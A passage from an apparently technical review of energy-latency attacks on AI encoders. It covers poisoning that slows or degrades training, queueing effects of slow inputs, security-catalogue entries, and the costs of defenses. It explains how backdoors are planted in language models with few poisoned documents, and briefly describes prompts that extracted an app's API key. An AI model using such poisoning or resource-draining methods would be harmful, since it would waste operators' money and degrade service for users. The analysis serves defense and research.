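These contrastive poisons also differ from a slowdown in that they give the encoder something easy to learn. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly classifiers learn poisoned data, using 25 poisons on CIFAR-10, each applied to the whole training set. For nearly 85% of the poisons, the training loss fell below 0.5 by epoch 10. The sooner a network reached that point, the lower its best accuracy on clean pictures tended to be. One of the most effective poisons consisted of four blocks of plain colour, arranged differently for each class, which a network can learn to recognise almost immediately.

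This comparison is between poisons, so it doesn't by itself prove that a poisoned network learns faster than a clean one, but the way the poisons work makes that plausible. He and colleagues found that SimCLR's encoder matched variants of each poisoned picture almost perfectly, while variants of each clean picture stayed far apart. Wang and colleagues saw a much lower contrastive loss with their poison than with an older one that barely affects contrastive learning.

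The effect on training computation again depends on the stopping rule. A developer who stops when the training loss reaches a target would stop sooner with such poison, giving an amplification factor below 1 and a bad encoder. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, the accuracy of SimCLR's encoder on clean data fell sharply after the first few epochs, then rose slowly through the middle and later stages of training. A developer who tracks that accuracy might keep training in the hope of a full recovery, and waste a lot of computation. But the accuracy stayed so far below normal that the developer would probably suspect the data first.

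Chen and Li's poison makes images harder to learn but leaves final accuracy nearly intact, while the contrastive poisons make the training task easier and greatly reduce final accuracy. A large accuracy drop from a contrastive poison is therefore no evidence that Chen and Li's poison would work on an encoder.

### How much can an outsider insert?

Many web datasets contain only image addresses and captions, so anyone who trains on one has to download the images later. Some of the domain names have expired by then, and an attacker can buy them and serve different images at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have used this method to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, for about $60.

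That share comes to 40,000 pairs. The table scales the other doses to a dataset of the same size.

| Attack | Share altered | Pairs out of 400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expired domains, for about $60 | 0.01% | 40,000 |
| Slower classifiers (Chen and Li) | 2–18% | 8–72 million |
| Worse than useless data for SimCLR (He and colleagues) | More than 20% | More than 80 million |
| Contrastive poisons at full strength | 100% | 400 million |
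| Data ordering (Shumailov and colleagues) | 0% | None, but needs access to the training system |

Even Chen and Li's smallest dose is 200 times what the $60 would buy. Their attacker could also read the whole dataset and alter chosen pictures in place, whereas a buyer of expired domains gets only the addresses that are for sale. The $60 figure shows that a small share is cheap, but a richer attacker could control more, and the owner of a large image-hosting site might supply a few percent of a dataset without buying anything.

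If 0.01% of the data were merely useless, it would lengthen training by 0.01%. By the gradient-noise estimate, poisoned pairs with 100 times the normal variance would raise the noise scale by about 1%, and so add up to 1% to the number of steps. On a million-dollar run, an attacker who spent $60 could waste up to $10,000 of computation. However, the developer would lose this money only if they trained to a quality target, and they couldn't distinguish a 1% delay from the ordinary variation between runs. To double the noise scale, the same 40,000 pairs would need about 10,000 times the normal variance, or gradients 100 times as long as usual.

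### Why a backdoor needs so little poison

Some poisoning attacks work with far less poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in language models with about 250 documents. The number of documents hardly changed across models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Planting a backdoor is a very different task from slowing training, so this result doesn't show that 250 documents could slow training too.

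A backdoor links a rare trigger to a particular response. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the link. The model needs to see the trigger and response together only a certain number of times, and adding more clean data doesn't undo much of what it has learned.

To slow training, poison has to interfere with everything else the model learns, and clean data counteracts that interference. The size of the slowdown depends on the poison's share of each batch, and a fixed number of poisoned samples makes up a smaller share as the dataset grows. If 250 poisoned pairs were scattered among 400 million and each batch held 32,768, only about one batch in 49 would contain any. In the other 48, training would proceed as it does on clean data, though from weights that earlier poison might have changed. The exception would be a sample that could set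 off a loss spike on its own, but the evidence for such samples is weak.

A good backdoor also leaves ordinary performance alone, because otherwise the developer might notice it. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a model trained to follow written instructions, which learned most of its ordinary task before it learned a backdoor triggered by the phrase "James Bond". After two epochs, its ordinary accuracy was only 4.5% below its level after ten, while the backdoor worked 21.4% of the time, compared with 92.8% after ten. There was no clean run for comparison, so a small delay can't be ruled out, but little ordinary learning was left to slow down by the time the model learned the backdoor.

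## What happens to a service when its encoder slows down?

A slow input also delays other people's requests, because they wait for the same server. How long they wait depends heavily on how busy the server already was. If the service rents extra servers automatically, the operator may notice only a larger bill.

### A few slow requests in a queue

Suppose an encoder runs on one server and takes 10 milliseconds per request. Sixty requests arrive per second on average, so the server is busy 60% of the time. Some requests still have to wait, because they arrive at random times and sometimes bunch together. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula from queueing theory gives the mean wait before the server starts on a request:

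$$W = \frac{\lambda\,E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the arrival rate, $E[S^2]$ is the mean squared processing time, and $\rho$ is the utilisation, the share of time the server is busy. With 0.06 arrivals per millisecond, the mean wait is $0.06 \times 100 / (2 \times 0.4)$, or 7.5 milliseconds.

Now suppose 1% of requests take 200 milliseconds instead of 10. The mean processing time rises to 11.9 milliseconds and utilisation to 71%. The mean squared processing time rises much more, from 100 to 499, so the mean wait becomes $0.06 \times 499 / (2 \times 0.286)$, or about 52 milliseconds. An ordinary request used to take 17.5 milliseconds including the wait, and now takes about 62.

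| Share of slow requests | Slow requests per minute | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60% | 7.5 ms |
| 0.5% | 18 | 66% | 26 ms |
| 1% | 36 | 71% | 52 ms |
| 2% | 72 | 83% | 157 ms |
| 3% | 108 | 94% | 671 ms |
| About 3.5% | About 126 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The server saturates at about 3.5%. Beyond that, work arrives faster than the server can do it, and the queue grows until the attack stops or the operator intervenes.

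Most of the added delay comes from the uneven processing times. If additional ordinary requests had raised utilisation to 71%, the mean wait would be only 12.5 milliseconds. A 200-millisecond request does more harm because it blocks the server while about 12 others arrive.

The calculation assumes that the server handles one request at a time in order of arrival, that requests arrive independently, that nobody gives up waiting, and that the attack lasts long enough for the queue to settle. It also assumes that slow requests replace ordinary ones, so the total stays at 60 per second. An attacker could do more damage by sending slow requests in bursts. Ten arriving at once add 2 seconds of work. The server has only 40% of its time to spare, so it needs about 5 seconds to clear the backlog, and the roughly 300 ordinary requests that arrive meanwhile wait about a second longer on average.

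Larger services are harder to overload. With ten such servers and 600 requests per second, a slow request occupies one server while the others keep handling requests, and it takes about 21 slow requests per second to saturate the service instead of 2. Batching also changes these numbers, because padding can make one long text slow its whole batch.

The 20-fold slowdown in this example is close to the rise in operations from a 32-token query to a 512-token text, but attacks on early exit and token pruning in transformers mostly reach factors of only 1.2 to 2.6. If 1% of requests took 20 milliseconds instead of 10, the mean wait would rise only from 7.5 to 7.8 milliseconds. To double the mean wait with such requests, the attacker would have to send about one in every six requests the service receives.

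### Who pays for the extra work

If a share $p$ of requests takes $A$ times the usual computation, total computation rises by $p(A-1)$. In the example, that is $0.01 \times 19$, or 19%. With a fixed number of servers, the operator pays a little more for electricity, and the main effect on users is a longer wait.

Many cloud services instead rent more servers automatically when utilisation rises. Returning to 60% utilisation would take 19% more server time, so a monthly bill of $10,000 would become $11,900. Users would notice little except while a new server was starting up and loading the encoder's weights. If the operator caps the number of servers, an attack that makes the service need more than that causes delays again.

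MITRE, a US non-profit, lists running up a service's bill as an attack in its own right in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *Cost Harvesting*, a copy of the ATLAS entry in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue, describes attackers who overload a service to harm its owner financially. The attack can trigger automatic scaling, which raises the bill further, or fill the queues and delay legitimate users. The operator could see both, with queues filling first and the bill growing once the extra servers start.

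An encoder provider's losses also depend on how it charges. If it charges per request, it earns the same for a 200-millisecond request as for a 10-millisecond one. If the price covers 20 milliseconds of server time, the provider profits on ordinary requests, but each slow one uses 180 milliseconds that the price doesn't cover.

A flat price per token charges senders more for long inputs, but not enough to cover all the extra work. An 8,192-token document has 256 times as many tokens as a 32-token query but takes about 706 times as many operations in the 12-layer encoder, so the provider earns only a little over a third as much per operation. Per-token pricing also doesn't cover the extra computation when an attack prevents early exits. The SAME attack more than doubled BERT's computation on film reviews by changing a few words, which would leave the token count and price about the same.

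Customers of a paid encoder service often pay to process input that other people send. If a retailer passes every product review to a service that charges per token, an attacker can raise the retailer's bill by posting very long reviews. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, uses the term "denial of wallet" in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* for attacks that run up a pay-per-use bill through a high volume of operations. Crafted inputs would let an attacker do the same with fewer requests.

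On a battery-powered device, a slower encoder shortens battery life. Suppose a phone uses 1 joule to encode each of 10,000 photographs so that its owner can search them. That takes about 19% of a 15-watt-hour battery. An attack with an amplification factor of 1.5 on every photograph would raise this to about 28%, but the attacker would have to get altered photographs or a poisoned encoder onto the phone. The phone tests of sponge poisoning support a much weaker claim than that of Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, who write that energy attacks can effectively drain a phone's battery.

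Time can matter more than energy on a robot or a camera. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. If the encoder normally needs 25 milliseconds, a slowdown by a factor of 1.4 raises this to 35, and the device has to skip some pictures or fall behind.

### Search, moderation and retrieval behind one encoder

An online marketplace might use one encoder to encode shoppers' search queries, check new listings for banned goods, and find help pages for a chatbot to use in its answers. In this example, the encoder receives 60 requests per second: 30 from search, 20 from moderation and 10 from the chatbot.

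An attacker needs access to only one of these jobs. If anyone can post a listing, the attacker can post some that take 200 milliseconds to encode. If 3% of listings are slow, then 1% of all requests are slow, and the mean wait rises to 52 milliseconds for search and the chatbot as well as for listings.

A search system usually encodes its documents in advance and stores the vectors. The attack leaves those vectors intact, but the system must still encode each query before it can compare the query with them. Users may not notice an extra 45 milliseconds. If queries arrive faster than the encoder can process them, vector search stops working even though the index and the database still work. The operator could fall back on keyword matching, with worse results.

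When a marketplace uses an encoder to moderate listings, the effect of a slowdown depends on what the program does when the encoder takes too long. If it holds listings back, honest sellers wait. If it publishes them unchecked, the attacker can use the slowdown to get banned goods past the filter. The encoder's vectors would still be correct, so testing its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

A chatbot that looks up help pages has to encode each question before it can search them. An extra 45 milliseconds hardly matters if the answer takes several seconds to write, but five searches in a row would add about 225 milliseconds. If a search times out, the chatbot may answer without the help pages and get facts wrong.

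Programs that resend late requests make the queue worse, because the server still processes the copies nobody is waiting for. Suppose resending raises the total from 60 to 66 requests per second, with 1% still slow. Utilisation rises to 79% and the mean wait from 52 to 77 milliseconds. That makes more requests late, so the programs resend even more. This can saturate a service that would have coped with the slow inputs alone.

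### Shared servers and shared weights

The marketplace could instead send its requests to an encoder hosted by another company. Unrelated customers would then depend on the same servers, and an attack through one customer's website could slow search for all the others. A large provider has more spare capacity than a single website and may divide its servers into separate groups, so an attacker would need more slow requests to cause a general failure. Such a failure would, however, affect all of the provider's customers at once.

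When customers download the weights and run the encoder on their own servers, overloading one customer's server does not slow the others. However, an input that stops one copy from dropping tokens should do the same to every copy with the same weights and settings. An attacker can therefore prepare such inputs on their own computer, without sending the victim any test queries.

The damage to each copy still varies, because one customer may accept 512 tokens and another 8,192, or one may use a chip that skips zeros while another uses an ordinary graphics processor. An attacker who relies on crafted inputs also has to reach each service separately, whereas a poisoned weights file slows every service that installs it. The measured increases from poisoning are mostly in simulated energy, though, and give little reason to expect long queues.

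### Images that make a decoder write more

In many systems, a decoder turns the encoder's vectors into text. A captioning system, for example, encodes a photograph once and then generates a description one token at a time. An attacker can alter the photograph so that the decoder generates far more tokens than usual.

*NICGSlowDown* (2022) introduced such an attack on image-captioning systems. It exploits the fact that these systems become less efficient as their captions get longer. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, extended the idea to larger models that take an image and text as input. These models write until they produce an end-of-sequence token or reach a preset maximum length. The main part of the attack makes the end token less likely at every position, by minimising

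$$\mathcal{L}_1(x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^{\text{EOS}}(x')$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $N$ is the number of tokens written, and $f_i^{\text{EOS}}$ is the probability of ending at position $i$.

Lowering this probability isn't always enough, because each token depends on the ones before it and may lead the model back to the same short description. Gao and colleagues add two more terms. One pushes the probabilities at each position towards a uniform distribution, so the model picks less predictable tokens. The other makes the model's internal vectors for the tokens more varied, which discourages it from settling into a coherent description. The attack changes the pixels in small steps within a fixed limit, adjusting the balance between the three terms as it goes.

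The tests covered four models (BLIP, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) and used 1,000 images each from MS-COCO and ImageNet. Across the models, the altered images made the output 7.87 times as long on MS-COCO and 8.56 times as long on ImageNet. Energy use and response time rose roughly in proportion to output length. In the main tests, the attacker knew the model's architecture and weights.

These factors come from the decoder. The attack changes the pixel values but not the image size, so a dense image encoder performs the same number of operations as before. If the encoder takes 20 milliseconds and the decoder writes 20 tokens at 20 milliseconds each, an attack that makes the output eight times as long raises the total from 420 to 3,220 milliseconds, a factor of 7.7. The encoder still takes 20 milliseconds, so its share of the total falls from about 5% to 0.6%.

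The encoder still matters to the attack because the altered pixels can affect the decoder only through the encoder's vectors. The encoder's other users may also face delays. If the marketplace ran a captioning model on the same graphics processor as its search encoder, a long caption could delay search queries. An operator who timed only whole requests might blame the encoder for a delay that began in the decoder.

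### How security catalogues classify the threat

NIST, MITRE and OWASP all have entries that cover costly inputs, but none of these entries is specific to encoders.

| Catalogue | Entry | Systems it covers | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Energy-latency attack | Predictive AI | Loss of availability |
| MITRE ATLAS | Denial of AI Service | AI services in general | Slow or unavailable service |
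| MITRE ATLAS | Cost Harvesting | AI services in general, especially pay-per-use ones | Higher bills |
| OWASP | Unbounded Consumption | Applications built on large language models | Outages, higher bills and model theft |

The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) divides AI into predictive and generative systems. It lists energy-latency attacks under availability for predictive systems, and defines them as attacks that cancel the benefits of hardware and model optimisations. This definition fits attacks on zero skipping or early exit better than it fits long inputs, which make a dense encoder do more work without cancelling any optimisation.

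Vassilev and colleagues' classification of generative systems has no separate category for energy-latency attacks, although its diagram includes "Increased Computation" under availability. An encoder could belong in either half of the taxonomy. It returns vectors and generates nothing, but the generative half covers foundation models, including the self-supervised pre-training that many encoders use. NIST's web page for the report notes an unspecified error on the index page that lists energy-latency attacks, but the main text also places these attacks under availability.

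ATLAS separates attacks by their effect. MITRE D3FEND's *Denial of AI Service* covers floods of requests that degrade or shut down a service, and mentions inputs crafted to need a lot of useless computation. Cost Harvesting covers attacks that raise the bill. Under it, MITRE D3FEND's *Excessive Queries* covers large numbers of ordinary requests, and its *Resource-Intensive Queries* covers inputs that need more computation each, including sponge examples. According to the latter, a few of these inputs may be harder to detect than a flood. The slow listings at the marketplace would count as resource-intensive queries if the aim was a larger bill, and as denial of service if the aim was an outage.

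OWASP's entry is the broadest, with examples ranging from floods of inputs with different lengths to copying a model through its API, which OWASP includes because the attacker also needs many queries. OWASP considers the root problem to be an application that lets users run too many inferences without control. It wrote the entry for language models, but the problem applies equally to encoders.

The ATLAS and OWASP entries describe attacks on a running service, and NIST's category depends on query access to the model. None of them covers poisoned data that lengthens pre-training, the other half of the threat Jia and colleagues described in 2021.

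### Exercises and real incidents

ATLAS also grades techniques by the evidence for them. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research.
- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets users sort techniques by this grade.

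PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of MITRE's ATLAS data, lists *Denial of AI Service* as "demonstrated" and Cost Harvesting as only "feasible". The copy may be out of date, so these grades are weaker evidence than MITRE's own pages.

The two cases behind the "demonstrated" grade are exercises, and neither involves an encoder. In 2023, someone tested MathGPT, a public application that used GPT-3 to turn maths questions into Python code and ran it. The tester used misleading questions to obtain the application's API key and carry out a denial-of-service attack, and could also have used up its query budget. In the other case, from 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could copy login tokens from the memory of chatbot applications and impersonate the user. Both attacks exploited weaknesses in the software around the model, so they provide little evidence of how much computation a crafted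 input can cause.

In the Azure translation test, Shumailov and colleagues did slow a commercial service with crafted text, but they did so as research.

OWASP's references include a security incident at Sourcegraph, a company that makes tools for programmers, that involved manipulated API limits and a denial-of-service attack. The incident is relevant to the cost of running AI services, but it isn't evidence that anyone has attacked an encoder with crafted inputs.

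An operator might not recognise such an attack. In the queueing example, 36 of the 3,600 requests per minute are slow ones from the attacker, but the total doesn't change, so an alarm that counts requests would not go off. The slow requests might look like ordinary long documents. With automatic scaling, the main symptom would be a bill 19% higher than expected, which an operator could easily attribute to normal growth. Public incident reports may therefore miss some of these attacks.

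## Which defenses cost less than the attack?

A defense that screens for attacks usually has to examine every request, and most requests come from ordinary users. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues therefore argue that a defense has to use less computation and energy than the attack could waste. Simple measures such as a token limit easily meet this requirement, but some of the more elaborate defenses use more computation than the attacks they stop.

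### The break-even test

Let $q$ be the share of requests that are attacks, $D$ the cost avoided on each one, and $c$ the cost of screening one request. In computation alone, screening pays when

$$c < qD$$

In the queueing example, 1% of requests take 200 milliseconds instead of 10. A screen that turned each of them into an ordinary request would avoid 190 milliseconds, so it could take up to 0.01 × 190, or 1.9 milliseconds per request. The limit is much lower for weaker or rarer attacks:

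| Share of attacks | Time avoided per attack | Most the screen can take per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 190 ms | 1.9 ms |
| 1% | 10 ms | 0.1 ms |
| 0.01% | 190 ms | 0.019 ms |
| 0.01% | 10 ms | 0.001 ms |

The 10-millisecond rows describe an attack that doubles the work, which is near the upper end for early exit and token pruning in transformers.

The share $q$ is an average over all the time the screen runs. If attacks make up 1% of requests on one day in 100 and 0% on the other days, $q$ is 0.01% for a screen that is always on. An operator who switches the screen on only when processing times rise can keep $q$ close to 1%.

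Screens also make mistakes. Suppose a screen catches a share $r$ of the attacks and refuses a share $f$ of the legitimate requests, and each such refusal costs $L$. The condition becomes

$$c + (1-q)fL < qrD$$

The limit falls from 1.9 to about 1.0 milliseconds when $r$ is 80%, $f$ is 0.5% and $L$ is equivalent to 100 milliseconds of server time. Out of 100,000 requests, this screen would stop 800 attacks, miss 200 and refuse 495 legitimate requests. $L$ is the hardest number to estimate, because a shop that refuses a search query may lose a sale.

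A screen that fails the test can still be justified if it reduces delay for other users. A perfect screen that takes 2 milliseconds uses slightly more server time than it saves, but in the queueing example it cuts the mean wait from 52 to 15 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond screen on the same server raises utilisation to 90% and the mean wait to 68 milliseconds, which is longer than the wait under attack with no screen.

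### Caps on tokens and resolution

A token cap limits how much computation an attacker can force by lengthening the input. The tokenizer has to run anyway, so checking its token count adds almost no work and passes the break-even test at nearly any attack share. The cap has to count tokens rather than characters, but a generous byte limit before tokenization is still useful because tokenizing a huge file takes time.

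Search queries and documents can have different token caps. For the 12-layer encoder, a 512-token cap allows an amplification factor of 18 over a 32-token search query. Capping queries at 64 tokens reduces this factor to 2, and documents can keep the 512-token cap.

A 64-token limit hurts users with long texts and those who write in scripts that the tokenizer splits finely. Sixty-four tokens may hold 40 or more English words but far fewer in another language. Cutting off long texts instead of refusing them could let a seller evade moderation by putting the banned part of a listing after the cut.

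A service can also split a long document into pieces. Processing 8,192 tokens as sixteen pieces of 512 takes about 1,550 GFLOPs, compared with about 3,900 in one pass, because tokens in different pieces don't interact. The service then needs to limit the number of pieces per request, or the cap no longer bounds the work.

Scaling every image to a fixed size means that none takes more compute than normal to process, but it loses fine detail, such as small print in a scanned page. The program should also check the dimensions in the file's header before it decompresses the image. A plain white image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels is a small file but takes up about 300 megabytes once decompressed.

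Removing invisible characters stops one easy way to add tokens. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest filtering characters by their Unicode numbers and checking what share of the tokens the tokenizer marks as unknown. The second check fails with tokenizers that fall back on single bytes, because they rarely or never produce an unknown token. Filtering also damages legitimate text in Persian and several Indian scripts, which use zero-width characters in ordinary writing.

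An attacker facing a length cap can send more inputs that just fit under it. They can also target early exit or token pruning, where the attack text need not be longer than normal.

### Time and energy cut-offs

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a more general limit in their work on sponge examples. The operator measures how much time or energy natural inputs take, sets a threshold, and stops any inference that exceeds it. This limits the waste from each input whatever the cause, including loops in the software around the encoder, which a token cap does not limit.

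A cut-off at 50 milliseconds would reduce the mean wait in the queueing example from 52 to about 10 milliseconds. The service still spends 50 milliseconds on each attack input without producing a useful result. If a program automatically resends the refused input, the service spends another 50 milliseconds.

If the operator sets the time limit so that 99% of natural inputs finish, the service refuses one legitimate request in 100, and most of these will be long documents. Elapsed time is also a poor measure on a busy server, because waiting or padding can make an ordinary request run late. Counting the operations or layers each input uses avoids mistaking these delays for an attack.

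A classifier with early exits can still return an answer when it is cut off, using the last exit it reached. If BERT normally stops after 5 of 12 layers, a limit of 8 layers reduces the highest average amplification factor from 2.4 to 1.6. An encoder that returns only vectors cannot do this unless its developers trained the intermediate vectors to be usable, because a vector from layer 8 may not be comparable with stored vectors from layer 12.

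A cut-off limits the damage per request, but an attacker who learns the threshold will aim just below it, so the operator also has to limit the number of requests.

Krithivasan and colleagues suggest using the same measurements to alert the user when energy consumption leaves its usual range. They point out that the alert only detects the attack. It doesn't recover the lost time or energy.

### Quotas and prices

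A quota on encoder time restricts slow requests more than a quota on the number of requests does, and measuring the time takes almost no computation. With a limit of 200 requests per minute, one account could send all 36 slow requests per minute in the queueing example. A limit of 2 seconds of encoder time per minute still allows 200 ordinary requests of 10 milliseconds each, but only 10 slow ones of 200 milliseconds, so the attacker would need four accounts.

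Capping each account's usage limits the total waste from that account, whichever method the attacker uses. It works well where accounts require a payment card and badly where anyone can register in seconds. It also restricts legitimate users who have unusually large jobs or share an account or network address with many others.

Providers can also charge by the number of operations each input requires. They would then no longer lose money on long inputs, but a retailer that passes strangers' reviews to the encoder would pay the whole bill. The retailer can cap the length of reviews or set a spending limit, though reaching that limit would cause an outage.

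Early exit makes such prices unpredictable, because two reviews of the same length may take different amounts of computation. The provider could instead charge everyone for the full network and keep the savings from ordinary inputs. An attack would then reduce the provider's profit without causing a loss on the request. Honest customers, however, would pay more than their inputs cost to process.

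Charging per request also makes black-box search more expensive. At a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand requests, the roughly 200,000 queries in the Azure translation test would cost about $200. An attacker who downloads a public encoder and prepares inputs locally avoids these charges.

Sending the same few effective inputs repeatedly is risky for an attacker because, as Cinà and colleagues note, a service can track past queries and block users who send many similar ones. Exact copies are easy to find with checksums, but near-copies take more work to detect. An attacker could respond by adding one universal perturbation to many different photographs, or by generating a new flat picture each time.

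### Separate queues

A service can keep slow requests from delaying ordinary ones without refusing any requests. The table shows the mean time from arrival to result in the queueing example when 1% of requests take 200 milliseconds. The third row assumes that the program can pause a slow request between the encoder's 12 layers and that every layer takes the same time.

| Arrangement | Ordinary request | Slow request |
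|---|---|---|
| One queue, in order of arrival | 62 ms | 252 ms |
| Ordinary requests first | 47 ms | 329 ms |
| Ordinary requests first, with pauses between layers | 20 ms | About 600 ms |
| A second server for slow requests | 17 ms | 214 ms |

Giving ordinary requests priority has limited benefit because a slow request that has already started still blocks the server. Pausing the slow request solves most of this problem without new hardware. A second server works best but would be busy only 12% of the time, which is expensive for a service with one server and much less so for a service with dozens.

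Separate queues limit how long an attack delays other users, but not how much computation it uses. Most of the remaining loss falls on people with legitimate long documents, who now wait behind the attacker's. The operator also has to recognise a request that needs heavy computation before running it, which is easy for long texts because the program can count their tokens. But a review crafted to avoid early exits looks ordinary when it arrives, so the program can move it to the slow queue only after it has passed through several layers without exiting. Attackers who want to delay searches would choose such inputs, or send many requests just short enough for the fast queue.

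### Capacity for the cost ceiling

An operator can also buy enough servers to handle the expected number of requests even if every request uses the maximum compute allowed. An attacker can then overload the service only by sending more requests than expected.

Planning for the worst case gives up part of the saving that justified using an adaptive encoder. If BERT normally runs 5 of its 12 layers, planning for all 12 takes 2.4 times as many servers. The operator still saves electricity on ordinary days, but the extra servers stand idle. Planning for only 10% of requests to use all 12 layers takes 14% more capacity, which may be a reasonable compromise. Full protection is rarely affordable when text length varies. A service that expects 32-token queries would need 18 times its normal capacity to handle 512 tokens in every request.

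Krithivasan and colleagues found that the lowest share of zeros among attacked pictures was 1.58 to 1.78 times lower than the lowest share among clean ones. Designers who planned for the clean picture with the fewest zeros would therefore still have underestimated the attack. To be safe, a chip that exploits zeros has to be designed as if there were none, and Krithivasan and colleagues say that over-designing a system in this way essentially loses the benefit of exploiting them.

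A design with fixed savings, such as one that always drops the same share of tokens, avoids the choice. It wastes some computation on easy inputs and may drop useful tokens from hard ones, so ordinary users get slightly worse results.

### Filtering the perturbation out of images

Caps and quotas leave the encoder unchanged. Other defenses are meant to remove the attack from the input or to train a network that resists it.

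Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DefQ*, present a filter against DeepSloth, the attack on early exits in image classifiers. They assume that the owner bought the network and can't retrain it, so the filter changes only the picture, inside the camera's sensor. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns:

1. Before deployment, the defender studies how DeepSloth's perturbations change the strength of each pattern.
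2. From these statistics, the defender builds a table that sets how coarsely to round each pattern.
3. In use, the filter transforms every picture and rounds the patterns according to the table, which should remove most of the perturbation.

Qiu and colleagues tested the filter on three early-exit networks with three kinds of perturbation. In one example, a clean picture left a 56-layer network at the first of 27 exits, while the attacked versions took none of them. The researchers report that the filter lets attacked pictures exit early again, makes predictions on them more accurate and has little effect on clean pictures.

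The filter uses little enough computation to pass the break-even test. If it processes pictures in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as JPEG compression does, transforming a 224-by-224 colour picture and converting it back takes roughly 10 million operations. The 12-layer image encoder needs about 35 billion. If early exits normally save half of the encoder's work and an attack forces it to do all of it, the filter breaks even at about six attacks per 10,000 pictures.

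It is less clear how long the protection would last. Qiu and colleagues fitted the rounding table to DeepSloth, and Brachemi Meftah and colleagues consider it uncertain how the table would affect other attacks. An attacker who knows the table could put the perturbation into patterns that the filter preserves.

In their survey, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues call DefQ the only defense proposed so far, but *Can't Slow Me Down* presents another, for object detectors. It addresses attacks that overload a detector's post-processing, a step that an encoder doesn't have.

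### Defending the savings from zeros

Krithivasan and colleagues tried four defenses against their attack on chips that skip zeros. They chose methods that add little computation, because a defense that adds a lot would slow inference, as the attack does.

Activation thresholding sets every activation below a small positive threshold to zero. Input quantization rounds the picture's pixel values to fewer levels, and compression saves the picture as a lower-quality JPEG. Both are meant to blur the perturbation. Adversarial training adds attacked pictures to the training set.

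Thresholds that left accuracy intact had a negligible effect on the attack. Thresholds that lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 5% weakened the attack's effect on sparsity by only 6–8%. For one small CIFAR-10 network, rounding pixels to 4 bits or saving pictures at JPEG quality 85 also lowered accuracy by 5% and weakened the attack by 5–6%. Adversarial training gave similar results. The attacker in these tests didn't adapt to the defenses, so one that did might do even better.

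Thresholding can remove the many small positive activations this attack creates, but it can also remove small activations that clean pictures produce, and the network probably needs many of those.

JPEG compression did surprisingly little, given that DefQ, which rounds the same kind of wave patterns, is reported to work well. One likely reason is that Krithivasan and colleagues tested their defenses against perturbations of any size, while DeepSloth's changes are too small to see, and coarse rounding removes small changes more easily than large ones. DefQ's rounding table is also fitted to one particular attack, unlike JPEG's general one.

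Stronger filters exist, but most use too much energy to be worthwhile. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues mention diffusion models, which remove noise from a picture in repeated passes through a large network. Krithivasan and colleagues left out generative models because they take too much computation. If the attack adds 2% to the encoder's energy use, even a filter that uses 1% as much energy as the encoder saves energy overall only when more than half of all pictures are attacks.

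### Adversarial training for text encoders

Coalson and colleagues tried adversarial training on ALBERT with PABEE, which stops once enough consecutive exits give the same prediction. During training, they attacked 20% of the texts in each batch. The table shows the model's computation as a share of the full network's, before and after their WAFFLE attack. In the defended rows, the attacked training texts came from an ordinary attack designed to cause wrong answers.

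| Task | Training | Work on ordinary text | Work under attack | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | Normal | 63% | 92% | 93%, 50% |
| SST-2 | Adversarial | 96% | 96% | 92%, 59% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | Normal | 76% | 91% | 79%, 57% |
| RTE | Adversarial | 96% | 96% | 81%, 60% |

The defended network almost never exits early, so attacks can't slow it. It uses more computation on an ordinary review than the undefended network uses on an attacked one, so this defense would increase total computation even if every request were an attack. Running the original encoder without exits would give the same protection with less effort.

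Training on WAFFLE's own texts gave nearly the same result. Coalson and colleagues then lowered the required number of agreements from six to two, to encourage earlier exits. In three of four cases, the network still skipped only 5–13% of the work. In the fourth, it skipped 65%, but its accuracy on RTE fell to 53%, little better than guessing between the two answers. Hong and colleagues also found adversarial training ineffective against DeepSloth in image classifiers.

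### Cleaning text before encoding

Many of WAFFLE's texts contain grammatical errors, so Coalson and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct 50 attacked sentences from each of two tasks. They then ran the corrected sentences through ALBERT with PastFuture, the early-exit design that WAFFLE slowed most.

| Task | Cleaning tool | Average exit layer, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
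| MNLI | ChatGPT | 11.5, 7.5 | 54%, 66% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | ChatGPT | 9.6, 7.1 | 56%, 80% |
| MNLI | Grammarly | 11.5, 11.5 | 54%, 58% |
| QQP | Grammarly | 9.6, 9.5 | 56%, 58% |

Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, barely helped. The paper lists the two Grammarly results under each other's tasks, but their starting values match the tasks shown here.

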